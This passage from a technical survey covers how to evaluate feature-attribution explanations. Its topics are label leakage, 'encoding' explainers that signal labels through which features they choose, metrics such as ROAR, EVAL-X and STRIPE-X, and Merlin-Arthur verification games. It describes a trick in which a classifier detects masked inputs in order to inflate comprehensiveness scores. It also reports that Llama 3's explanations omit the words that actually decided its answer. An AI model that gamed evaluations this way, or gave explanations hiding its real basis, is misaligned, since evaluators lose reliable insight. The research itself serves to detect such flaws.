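Reviewing errors is the clearest example. Suppose a classifier gave a patient a 20 percent chance of readmission and the patient came back a week later. To find out what went wrong, the hospital runs SHAP for "readmitted" and looks at both ends of the ranked list of words. The words at the top counted towards readmission, and the words at the bottom outweighed them. If "discharged home with family" is at the bottom for one missed patient after another, the developers have something to investigate. Hiding the outcome from the explainer would be pointless here, because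 the hospital is only doing the review because it knows the outcome. A sensible test of these explanations is whether they lead the developers to a fault and whether fixing it reduces errors on new patients.

#### One class for every case

Jethani and colleagues defend class-dependent methods for questions about a single class, such as which parts of each molecule help to stop bacteria from growing. A chemist who wants to design better molecules is right to ask about that class every time, and because the choice is the same for every molecule, it can't reveal any molecule's label.

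The log score is a poor measure of such explanations, however. In the two-feature example, suppose the explainer always shows the feature that makes "readmitted" look more probable, for every patient:

| | Full input | Explaining "readmitted" for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return | −0.447 | −0.301 |
| Patients who don't return | −0.447 | −0.811 |
| **All patients** | −0.447 | −0.556 |

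The explainer scores worse overall than always showing $x_1$, because it presents a case for readmission even when the patient is doing well. This isn't a fault if the user asked for such a case.

The first row matters more. For patients who return, "readmitted" is the true label, so the fixed-class explainer shows them the same thing as the label-aware explainer, and the score is again −0.301. Testing only on those patients would therefore be a retrospective evaluation, even though the explainer was never given the label. The chemist could easily make this mistake by scoring explanations only on molecules already known to stop bacteria. A fixed class keeps the label out of the evaluation only if the test set includes cases of every class in their usual proportions.

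Jethani and colleagues say that the best way to evaluate a class-specific explanation is still an open question. For the molecules, researchers could build new ones around the highlighted parts and test whether they stop bacterial growth more often than molecules built around other parts.

#### What caused this outcome?

Commenges (2019) distinguishes prospective from retrospective causal questions in *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach*. A prospective question is about what difference it would make to give a patient one treatment or another. A retrospective question is about what caused an event that a patient has already experienced. He notes that research on smoking began in the 1950s with the retrospective question of why lung cancer was becoming more common.

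Commenges assesses whether a treatment contributed to an event by comparing the event's probability under that treatment with its probability under the alternative. Suppose 30 percent of patients like this one return if they go home on drug A, and 20 percent if they go home on drug B. If this patient took drug A and returned, the drug may well have been one of the causes. How large its role looks depends on whether one uses the ratio of the two probabilities, here 1.5, or their difference, here 10 percentage points. The effect of smoking on lung cancer, for example, looks large as a ratio but modest as a difference.

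The investigator uses the patient's outcome to choose which question to ask, but not which evidence to show, since both probabilities come from observations of many patients. In contrast, running SHAP on the true label and keeping the top 10 percent of words uses the label to select the evidence. Highlighted words also can't answer the causal question on their own. Hiding "drug A" from a classifier changes its prediction, but not which drug the patient took. If doctors tend to give drug A to sicker patients, its name will help to predict readmission even if the drug does no harm.

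### Teaching a student who sits the test without explanations

An explainer's knowledge of the true label can also be harmless if the people making predictions never see explanations of the cases they have to predict. For example, a senior doctor who knows which past patients were readmitted might mark the passages in their discharge summaries that a junior colleague should learn to notice. The junior doctor then predicts readmission for new patients from unmarked summaries. If the markings improve those predictions, the junior doctor has learned something from them, because the markings could not have revealed the new patients' outcomes.

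Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turned this idea into an automatic test:

1. A teacher model labels a set of texts, and an attribution method highlights the top 10 percent of the words (strictly, tokens) in each.
2. One student model trains on the texts, the teacher's labels and the highlights. Another trains on the texts and labels alone.
3. Both students predict the teacher's labels for new texts, with no highlights.
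4. The value of the explanations is the difference between the students in how often they agree with the teacher.

The labels here are the teacher's predictions, not the true labels, so the test evaluates explanations of the model. The protection against leakage would also work with true labels. A student already has the label of every training text, so a highlight that reveals the label adds no information, and the student receives no highlights at test time.

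To check this, Pruthi and colleagues included a deliberately useless explainer. The explainer highlighted the first tenth of a film review if the teacher called it positive, and the next tenth if the teacher called it negative. A scorer that saw these highlights at test time could learn to infer the label from their position, without reading the words. The table gives the percentage of new reviews on which students trained to direct their attention to the highlighted words agreed with the teacher.

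| Highlights during training | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Position gives away the label | 82.8 | 88.3 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| Words the teacher's attention weighted most | 93.9 | 95.2 |

The student did worse with the useless highlights than with none. A simpler student network that learned to predict the highlights as a second task appeared to be an exception. After 4,000 reviews, it scored 77.4 percent with the useless highlights and 71.1 percent with none. But it scored 75.8 percent with random highlights, so most of the gain probably came from having a second task, and neither difference was statistically significant.

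Pruthi and colleagues also trained students on correct labels with highlights made by people, which is closer to the case of the senior doctor. The highlights raised accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 percent with 600 film reviews, and from 81.1 to 84.0 percent with 1,200. The more words the researchers randomly removed from the highlights, the worse the students tended to do (a correlation of −0.72).

The methods that do well on this test aren't always the ones that do well on others. LIME came first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but its explanations gave the students in the table no measurable benefit. Pruthi and colleagues say LIME does well on those metrics because it fits its weights on altered sentences much like the ones the metrics use. Across all their students, the teaching scores agreed moderately with the two metrics, with a rank correlation of 0.39, where 1 would mean the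 same order.

The test has its own weaknesses. It requires training a student for every explainer, and the ranking depends somewhat on the student. The average rank correlation between different combinations of student and training method was 0.52. Explanations also help less as the student gets more training data. On a question-answering task, they added 7.9 points to the student's score after 250 examples, 2.9 after 4,000, and nothing after 16,000. A method's explanations could also improve students' scores on average and still give a one-sided picture of an individual patient, so a hospital that wants to show highlights to clinicians would need a prospective evaluation as well.

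Later work extended the approach to explanations in words. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), a stronger language model explains some examples to a weaker one, which then answers new questions without help. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy on these questions from 55 to 61.6 percent.

It is less clear that people learn from explanations the way these models do. Pruthi and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers 40 film reviews with highlights and asked them to guess the teacher model's answers on 20 more reviews without highlights. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, because otherwise workers could have guessed its answers by judging the reviews themselves. Workers who had seen random highlights were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for attention and 68 percent for LIME. The order means little, since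 each group had ten people and individuals differed widely, but it doesn't confirm the ranking from the automatic test. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out this mismatch and notes that the automatic test was not meant to reproduce the conditions of a human study. The simulated students in the 2022 paper receive information designed to match what a human participant would see.

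## How label-free explainers can still hide information

Withholding the true label from an explainer does not prevent encoding, in which the explainer signals its prediction through its choice of features, whatever those features contain. The explainer can still read the whole input, which is often enough to predict the label. Suppose an explainer has to show one word from each discharge summary, and it shows "the" for patients it expects to be readmitted and "and" for everyone else. Neither word is evidence about readmission, but a scorer that has learned this pattern can recover the explainer's prediction.

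### One pixel for ten digits

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), which predates the paper on label leakage. They tested L2X on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. L2X trains two networks together. A selector reads the whole image and chooses some pixels, and a predictor receives only those pixels and names the digit. With one pixel per image, the predictor was right 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that received all 784 pixels.

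The chosen pixel could be plain black background, so the digit had to be identified from the pixel's position rather than its value. Because the two networks trained together, they could develop a code in which one position meant 0, another meant 1, and so on. A surrogate trained on random masks had not learned this code and identified the digit correctly from the same pixels only 11.4 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

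Such a code needs only one pixel, because the pixel can be in any of 784 positions and there are only ten digits to encode. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label, there are no more labels than features, and every extra feature is penalized, then the best jointly trained pair selects at most one feature. It may select none, since an empty selection can also encode a label. Another jointly trained method in their experiments selected few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s.

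Spare positions can also encode uncertainty. One pixel might mean "7, with 90 percent probability" and another "7, with 60 percent probability". An explainer that shows 13 words of a 128-word summary can choose from about $2 \times 10^{17}$ selections, far more than it needs to encode a probability of readmission to any useful precision.

The same thing happened when the task was to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. L2X's accuracy was 75.0 percent with its own predictor and 54.0 percent with the independently trained surrogate, on a dataset where about half the patients had the condition. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods on 50 X-rays, and L2X came last on average. REAL-X, which the same paper introduced as a remedy, came first. REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, so the selector and predictor cannot learn a code together.

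### What counts as encoding

"The pixel was only background" is a judgement about images, and it doesn't carry over easily to blood tests or words. Puli and colleagues therefore define encoding statistically. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the explainer selects exactly that set. An explanation is encoding if, for selections and values that occur with positive probability,

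$$F(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq F(y \mid x_v = a).$$

An explainer's choice to show the values $a$ carries information beyond the values themselves if a reader who knows about the choice should assign the label different probabilities from a reader who knows only the values.

An explanation can encode information about the label only if two conditions hold. First, the displayed values must not determine whether the explainer would have selected those features. Second, among inputs with those values, the label's probabilities must differ between the cases where the explainer selects those features and the cases where it doesn't. An explainer that always shows the same features fails the first condition, and one that chooses by a coin toss unrelated to the label fails the second, so neither can encode. A reader can interpret a non-encoding explanation from its displayed values alone.

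Puli and colleagues describe three ways an explainer can encode information about the label. In *position-based* encoding, the information lies in which features the explainer shows, and their values are irrelevant. Their example is an explainer that shows a patient's height when bacterial pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a common cold is likely.

*Prediction-based* encoding is less obvious because the displayed feature looks like evidence. The explainer predicts the more likely label from the whole input, then shows the feature that, on its own, points most strongly to that label. For the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," the explainer uses "not great" to predict that the reviewer disliked the film. It then shows "terrible", which is more negative but describes the day. The explainer wouldn't have selected "terrible" if the film had been good, so the selection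 reveals something about the film that the word alone doesn't.

Methods that explain the predicted label can encode information in this way. In the three-label example for Lemma 3, the explainer did so by showing $x_2$ only when $x_1$ was 0.

Marginal encoding occurs when one input determines which other inputs matter. In a patient with chest pain, if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explainer that shows only the relevant image reveals something about the troponin level through its choice but never shows the level itself, so the reader may well conclude that troponin played no part.

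### A worked example with three bits

Puli and colleagues analyse marginal encoding using three independent fair coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each recorded as 0 or 1. With 90 percent probability, the label equals $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$. The encoding explainer looks at $c$ and shows only the bit the label depends on, $a$ or $b$.

A scorer that sees only $a = 1$ should give label 1 a probability of 70 percent. Half the time $c$ is 1 and the label matches $a$ with 90 percent probability, and the other half the label follows $b$, which makes a match with $a$ a 50–50 chance. But the encoding explainer shows $a$ only when it matters, so the displayed bit matches the label 90 percent of the time. The log score is

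$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.441.$$

| Explainer shows | Log score, taken at face value | Log score, scorer knows the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | −0.325 | −0.325 | 90% |
| $a$ if $c = 1$, $b$ if $c = 0$ | −0.441 | −0.325 | 90% |
| Always $a$ | −0.611 | −0.611 | 70% |
| Always $c$ | −0.693 | −0.693 | 50% |

The encoding explainer scores much higher than both honest one-bit explainers in the table, and no label-free one-bit explainer can beat it. By Lemma 2, its score cannot exceed the full-input score, and the two are equal only when the scorer knows the rule. An explainer that knows the true label and may show up to two bits can reach −0.147, far above the full-input score of −0.325. Apart from estimation error, comparing a score with the full-input score can therefore reveal label leakage, but never encoding by a label-free explainer.

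Although the encoding explainer shows the bit that matters, someone who sees $a = 1$ can't tell that the chance of label 1 is 90 percent rather than 70. And if $c$ changes while $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the explanation switches from one bit to the other for no visible reason.

### How existing scores treat encoding

ROAR scores an explanation highly if a model retrained without the selected features predicts poorly. In the three-bit example, removing the bit that the encoding explainer selects leaves the model with no useful information. When $c$ is 1, for instance, the model has only $b$ and $c$, which don't predict the label. ROAR therefore gives the encoding explanation the best possible score, the same as showing all three bits. "Always $a$" scores worse because the remaining bits still predict the label whenever $c$ is 0.

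Retraining can also make an attribution method look worse than it is. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces this to features that count against the class being explained. In the hospital example, ROAR removes "chest pain" and leaves "denies" when the named class is "readmitted", and does the reverse when it is "not readmitted". A retrained model can learn that "denies" now goes with readmission. It then predicts well from the remaining words, so ROAR's result wrongly suggests that the attribution method missed the important ones.

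Cai and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods on small image datasets using ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked features and retrains the model on the rest. With 90 percent of the features removed, all three methods did worse than random rankings. Cai and colleagues propose retraining on the highest-ranked features instead. Integrated Gradients then came first in all three tests, as they had expected on theoretical grounds.

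Their change deals with the leftover evidence but brings back the MNIST problem, because a model trained on an explainer's own extracts can learn its code. In the three-bit example, the encoding explainer would score −0.325, the same as the full input. They also offer a version that retrains only the final layer of the original classifier on a tenth of the training data, which they report is about 100 times faster. This gives the model less freedom to learn a code, but it could still learn one.

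Puli and colleagues describe another method, FRESH, as a variant of ROAR that deletes the selected features instead of masking them. The original paper, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), instead trains and tests a classifier on the extracted text alone. Puli and colleagues' proof about FRESH therefore doesn't apply to the original procedure, but their conclusion still holds. In the three-bit example, the extracted bit matches the label 90 percent of the time, so the classifier would again reach −0.325, and encoding would not lower the explainer's score.

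#### EVAL-X

EVAL-X does better because its scorer learns from random masks and predicts the label from the displayed values, without treating the choice of features as a clue. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X log score can't be encoding. An explanation gets that score only if its displayed values alone predict the label as well as the full input does, so the choice of features can't add any further information about the label.

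The guarantee covers only the optimum when explanation size is unrestricted. In the three-bit example, reaching that optimum takes two bits, $c$ and whichever bit $c$ points to. If the explainer may show only one bit, EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation first, above every non-encoding alternative. Real explanations nearly always have a size limit because they are meant to give people less to read.

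Hsia and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion, that two simple encoding schemes can get optimal EVAL-X scores. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they measure accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, while the theorem is about the log score. In the table, the encoding explainer gets 90 percent accuracy, the same as the full input. The log score penalises the scorer for assigning a probability of 70 percent when it should assign 90, but accuracy doesn't, so an evaluator who uses EVAL-X should report the log score.

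Even the log score depends on a good surrogate. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a faulty surrogate always outputs 1 when given one noise feature and 0 when given another. An explainer can then use these mistakes to encode the right answer, getting a perfect score by showing whichever noise feature triggers it.

Hsia and colleagues exploited a similar weakness to inflate comprehensiveness. They trained a detector to tell apart complete reviews, highlighted words alone, and reviews with the highlights removed. In the last two cases, the detector also inferred the predicted label. The classifier behaved normally on complete reviews and gave extreme answers on the others. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based highlights, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random ones. With the trick, random highlights outscored every real method without it, the best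 of which was LIME at 0.38.

### STRIPE-X

To rank honest explanations above encoding ones, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X log score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}(e) = \text{EVAL-X}(e) - \alpha\ \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

The quantity $I$ is the mutual information between the selection and the label, given the displayed values. It is zero if and only if the explanation doesn't encode. The weight $\alpha$ is 20 in all the experiments.

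In the three-bit example, a reader who sees $a = 1$ has 0.611 nats of uncertainty about the label (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). This falls to 0.325 if the reader learns that the explainer selected $a$, and so that $c = 1$, and rises to 0.693 if the reader learns that it didn't. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.509, and the selection adds 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 nats of information about the label. With the penalty, the encoding explainer's score becomes −0.441 − 20 × 0.102 ≈ −2.48. "Always $a$" and "always $c$" have no penalty and stay at −0.611 and −0.693.

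With two equally common labels, predicting from the label frequencies alone scores −0.693. A non-encoding explanation can't score lower than that, so any lower score is a sign of encoding. But an encoding explanation is sure to score below −0.693 only if the weight on the encoding penalty is large enough for that explanation. A weight of 2.5 would be enough in this example, but an explanation that encoded just 0.005 nats would lose only 0.1 at a weight of 20 and could stay above the threshold.

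Evaluators have to estimate the penalty with another model. This model predicts from the displayed values whether the explainer selected those features, first without the label and then with it. If the label improves the prediction, the selection carries information about the label.

Puli and colleagues tested this on images with four patches. The two on the left showed a colour, and the two on the right each showed a cat or a dog. The label was the top animal if the colour was blue and the bottom animal if it was red.

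| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives top scores to two of the three encoding explanations. EVAL-X ranks the same two above the non-encoding but uninformative explanation that always shows the bottom animal. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones.

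The score gap for marginal encoding is small, however, and the estimate behind it looks too low. If the two colours are equally common and the models recognise every animal, the selection provides 0.216 nats of information, which would give a STRIPE-X score of about −4.6. The reported −0.87 implies a penalty of only 0.023 nats, about a tenth of that. STRIPE-X ranked the explanations correctly here, but with estimates this low it could miss weaker encoding.

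REAL-X also failed the test. When limited to one patch, it chose the same one as the marginal-encoding explainer on every image. Training the predictor separately prevents the explainer and predictor from developing a private code, but the most predictive single patch is still the one the hidden colour indicates.

#### Explainers that have the true label

Puli and colleagues do not study explainers with access to the true label, which they leave to future work. The condition Oosterhuis and colleagues derived for selection without leakage includes the label, although the selectors they study see only the input.

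The STRIPE-X formula can also be applied to the label-aware explainer from the two-feature readmission example. The explainer shows $x_1$ in 80 percent of cases, and in those cases the value of $x_1$ and the fact that it was selected together determine the label. The selection adds 0.500 nats of information beyond the value itself. When the explainer shows $x_2$, the selection adds nothing. The average is therefore 0.400 nats, which lowers the score from −0.301 to about −8.3. However, the theorem about EVAL-X does not apply to label-aware explainers. By Lemma 1, they can score higher than the full input, so the explanation with the best EVAL-X score may be one that gives away the label.

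### Asking a language model to list every word it used

Puli and colleagues also looked for encoding in explanations from the language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short film reviews of the form "My day was [adjective] and the movie was [adjective]", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The second sentence acts as $c$ because it determines which adjective describes the film. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for the words that led to its answer.

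For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it", the model selected only "hollow". When the second sentence was instead an instruction to swap the adjectives, it selected "resplendent". In more than 70 percent of cases, the model selected the adjective that applied to the movie but not the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below the threshold of −0.69. The penalty accounts for the whole shortfall, since the EVAL-X part alone was −0.497, which is above the threshold. The selection carried 0.114 nats of information, which was multiplied by the weight of 20 to give a penalty of 2.28. The calculation covered the five most common selection patterns, which accounted for 8,136 of the reviews.

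The prompt may have contributed to the encoding, because it asked the model to include all the words it had looked at but also to select as few words as possible. A model that gave more weight to the second request would naturally drop the sentence about reversing the adjectives. The result establishes that these explanations encode, but a test without the request for brevity would be needed to measure how much they do so otherwise.

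### Choosing features without seeing the hidden ones

Another approach is to build explainers that can't encode. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose SUWR ("sequential unmasking without reversion"), which works as follows:

1. Start with every feature hidden, and choose the first one without looking at the case.
2. Look at the features revealed so far and decide whether to stop.
3. If not, use only those features to choose what to reveal next.
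4. Never hide a feature again.

Hidden values can't influence the selection, because the selector has no access to them. In the three-bit example, SUWR can reveal $c$ first and then $a$ or $b$, depending on the value of $c$, which matches the full-input score of −0.325 with two bits. If it may reveal only one bit, it must choose that bit without using any of the values, so its best score is −0.611 and it can't match the encoding explainer's −0.441. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that any leak-free method that shows one feature has this limitation, provided that every combination of feature values can occur.

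They also used SUWR to check existing methods. They built a problem with ten yes/no features in five pairs, where the label was the square of the number of pairs with two yeses. They then calculated the best accuracy leak-free selection could achieve for each number of selected features. L2X, REAL-X and two other methods, INVASE and TabNet, all exceeded this limit, so they must have been leaking. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from only two features. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it.

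A method that doesn't hide information in its choice of patches can still work with few of them. On a dataset of small clothing images, SUWR with six nine-pixel patches was more accurate than the best fixed set of ten found with a competing method. SUWR recognised one pair of trousers from two patches.

The condition set by Oosterhuis and colleagues is stricter than Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding. Suppose an explainer shows one feature for patients with odd record numbers and another for patients with even ones, and the numbers are unrelated to the outcome. Puli and colleagues would not call this encoding, because the choice of feature gives no information about the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues count it as leakage because the choice reveals whether the hidden record number is odd or even.

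SUWR's blind first step is a minor drawback for a table of vital signs, where it could reasonably begin with temperature for every patient. It is a bigger problem for discharge summaries, because if the features are word positions, SUWR might have to begin with, say, the 40th word of every summary, whatever that word is. Starting with a fixed section, such as the reason for admission, would make more sense, but the explanation would then be longer than the few words a busy clinician wants.

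## Testing an explainer by asking it to argue for the wrong label

An evaluator who gives the explainer the true label can use a *wrong-label test* to check whether the explainer could have argued just as convincingly for a false one. The evaluator asks the same explainer to argue for a false label and counts how often it convinces the scorer.

In the two-feature readmission example, suppose the scorer accepts whichever label the displayed feature points to. The explainer can then show supporting evidence for 94 percent of patients when given the true label and for 44 percent when given the false one. A stricter scorer that answers only when it is shown $x_1$ lowers these rates to 80 and 20 percent.

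| Which label the explainer can argue for successfully | Scorer accepts either feature | Scorer answers only on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true label | 56% | 80% |
| Both labels | 38% | 0% |
| Only the false label | 6% | 20% |

The 44 percent explains how the first rate can exceed 80 percent, the accuracy of the best rule based on the two features. The features conflict for 38 percent of patients, and for these patients the explainer can convince the scorer of whichever label it is told. It can't do this for any patient with the stricter scorer, because $x_1$ supports only one label for each patient.

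The two rates also give a lower bound on how often prospective use finds the true label. On the day of discharge, the hospital can run the explainer once for each label and accept a label only if its explanation is the only one that convinces the scorer. If the explanation for the true label convinces the scorer in a share $c$ of cases and the explanation for the false label does so in a share $w$, this procedure is right in at least $c - w$ of cases, because both explanations convince the scorer in at most $w$ of cases. This lower bound is 50 percent with the first scorer and 60 percent with the stricter one. Only the evaluator needs the true label, to measure $c$ and $w$.

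Both rates have to include all patients, even those for whom the scorer declines to answer. When the explainer has the true label, it shows $x_1$ only if $x_1$ supports that label, so the stricter scorer is right every time it answers. Its accuracy on answered cases alone would be 100 percent, again because of label leakage.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) builds a classifier around this test. Merlin is an explainer that selects part of the input to convince the scorer, Arthur, of the true class. Morgana selects part of the same input to convince Arthur of a wrong class. Arthur sees one selection without knowing who sent it, and either names a class or answers "Don't know!"

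*Completeness* is how often Arthur names the true class when Merlin makes the selection. *Soundness* is how often Arthur either names the true class or declines to answer when Morgana makes the selection. In the readmission example, the first scorer has 94 percent completeness and 56 percent soundness, and the stricter one has 80 percent for both.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the game with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither distinguishes a boat picture from an island picture. But if Merlin always shows sea for boats and sky for islands, Arthur can learn this code and classify every picture correctly. Hiding the label from Merlin would not prevent this encoding, because Merlin can recognise a boat.

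Morgana can exploit the code. Given a picture of a boat, Morgana shows the sky, and Arthur answers "island". To stop losing, Arthur has to decline to answer when shown only sea or only sky. Merlin's code then stops working, so Merlin has to show something that appears in only one class, such as the boat's hull.

### What completeness and soundness guarantee

Wäldchen and colleagues measure how informative Merlin's selections are by their *average precision*, $\Pr(M)$. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case belongs to the same class as a second case, drawn at random from all those that contain Merlin's selection from the first. If the classes are equally common, uninformative selections give 50 percent, and selections that determine the class give 100 percent.

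Precision is hard to measure directly, since a selection of 13 words may never occur in a second discharge summary. Completeness and soundness are easier, because they only require running the game on a test set. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the share of cases in which Merlin fails to convince Arthur, and $\epsilon_s$ the share in which Morgana succeeds, each taken from whichever class gives the worse result. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

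$$\Pr(M) \ \ge\ 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{r}{1 - \epsilon_c + r/B}, \qquad r = \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

Here $r$ is Morgana's success rate, scaled by two constants explained below.

The precision in turn implies that the mutual information between the selections and the class is at least $H(c) - H_b(\Pr(M))$, where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the class before seeing anything and $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes/no event with the given probability.

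The theorem requires two classes and exactly one correct class for every input. It also has three constants. One of them, $B$, is the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's, which is easy to calculate, but the other two are harder to determine.

The *relative success rate* $\alpha$ compares Morgana with Merlin on cases that contain a selection Merlin has used successfully. If Merlin convinces Arthur in all such cases from the right class, and Morgana convinces him in only half of those from the other class, $\alpha$ is 0.5. A low value means that Morgana is missing chances to convince Arthur, so the measured soundness is overstated.

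The *asymmetric feature correlation* $\kappa$ accounts for an unusual kind of dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 pictures. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and a seventh that shows six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and a seventh that shows all six fish. Whenever possible, Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur names the matching class. This strategy fails only on the two pictures with six objects, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit, so $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ are both 1/7.

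Yet every fish appears once in each class, so you can't tell a picture's class from a given fish, and the precision is 50 percent. Setting $\kappa = 1$ in the formula would wrongly guarantee 71 percent. The correct value is 6, because the fish are spread over six pictures in one class and crowded into a single picture in the other, and this lowers the guarantee to 36 percent. Without the two crowded pictures, the selections would fully determine the class. More generally, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that if Arthur and Merlin fail on only a small share of cases against a perfect Morgana, removing those cases leaves a dataset on which Merlin's selections determine the class.

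The guarantee is sensitive to these constants. Suppose there are two balanced classes, completeness is 95 percent, and Morgana succeeds in 1 percent of cases. With $\kappa = \alpha = 1$, the precision is at least 94 percent. With $\kappa = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the lower bound is 44 percent, which is too low to be useful because chance alone gives 50 percent.

We can also apply the bound to the readmission example if we assume that each record contains further details that settle the outcome but that the explainer is not allowed to show. Then $\kappa$ is 1.6, and the bound guarantees a precision of about 51 percent for both scorers, although the explainer's real precision is 76 percent. The bound is therefore of little use when a single feature leaves much uncertainty about the outcome.

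Nobody can currently check whether a real dataset has a low $\kappa$. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of selections a single input allows, but for a discharge summary that limit is far too high to be useful. They conjecture that a large $\kappa$ will usually be computationally hard for Merlin to exploit. They also argue that a Morgana at least as powerful as Merlin should keep $\alpha$ high, but they give an artificial counterexample in which Morgana would have to solve a much harder search problem than Merlin.

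### Experiments

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the game on census records, with a classifier meant to mimic an employer that accepts only men. Merlin could show one feature per person and was penalized for showing "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin switched to showing "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the choice of feature revealed the person's sex.

When the researchers required a soundness of at least 90 percent, Merlin went back to showing "sex" even though the penalty hadn't changed. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it, but completeness then fell to 45 percent, so the system couldn't discriminate by sex while hiding the feature.

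For comparison, ordinary networks were trained on the same task with a penalty when any of six attribution methods highlighted "sex". These networks were still more than 98 percent accurate, against at most 75 percent for a network without "sex" as an input. The penalised networks must therefore have used the feature, yet none of the methods highlighted it strongly.

The census result depended on removing "relationship" and "marital status", which correlate strongly with sex. When these were included, Merlin avoided "sex" and still reached a completeness of 71 percent, mostly by showing "relationship". This is consistent with the theory, because "relationship" is informative about sex. Someone reading the selections would still have to decide whether using "relationship" counts as discrimination.

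On pairs of handwritten digits, the researchers could measure precision directly because small selections recur across images. One selection from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. The bound, calculated by assuming that the unknown constants are small, was always below the measured precision. It was close for large selections but loose for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. In a test with five digits, the error rate without Morgana stayed low even when the selections were too small to be informative. With Morgana, it rose as the selections shrank.

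*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2025) extended the game to larger image datasets. Merlin and Morgana select concepts from a list instead of selecting pixels. For photographs, each concept is a word or phrase scored for how well it fits the image, and the provers may show 32 of them. Once trained, Merlin works from the image alone, so completeness here is a prospective accuracy.

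| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (ResNet-50), accuracy | 81.45% | 76.01% | 65.80% |
| Selecting pixels, completeness | 15.27% | 35.06% | 42.57% |
| Selecting pixels, soundness | 96.31% | 99.65% | 97.70% |
| Selecting concepts, completeness | 83.32% | 67.04% | 75.42% |
| Selecting concepts, soundness | 99.99% | 99.94% | 97.87% |

The pixel version has excellent soundness but does poorly on completeness. Soundness means little without completeness, because a scorer that always declines has perfect soundness. The concept version does well on both, although it scores nine points lower than the ordinary network on ImageNet.

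Turan and colleagues acknowledge that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ can't in general be estimated from data, and they use the theory to motivate the method instead of computing the bound. Their results therefore show that Arthur usually withstood the Morgana they trained, but don't certify how informative the concepts are.

They also trained on artificial scenes in which an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour grey, appeared with one class. When every training image had this shortcut, accuracy fell from 99.4 percent on similar images to 94.2 percent on images without it. The drop was smaller, from 99.6 to 98.9 percent, when 5 percent of the training images lacked the shortcut. Morgana can't expose a misleading feature if it indicates the right class in all the available data.

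### Earlier games with text

Researchers had already used adversaries to train models that select words from a text and predict its label from them. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) first runs an ordinary classifier on the whole text and gives the predicted label to the selector. In the notation used earlier, the selector is an $e(x, \hat{y})$ explainer, so testing it is a prospective evaluation.

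Yu and colleagues point out that a selector given the predicted label can more easily encode that label in what it highlights. For example, it could highlight a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. They therefore add an adversary that tries to predict the true label from the words left over. If the selector highlights only punctuation, the leftover words still reveal the label and the adversary succeeds. During training, the selector has to highlight words that predict the label well and leave too little evidence for the adversary to do the same.

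Yu and colleagues give the example of a review of a beer that "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water". Without the adversary, the selector picked ". looks", "no" and "no". With the adversary, it picked "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". They also prove that a selection is optimal for their training objective if it is short, predicts the label as well as the whole text, and leaves little information about the label in the rest of the text.

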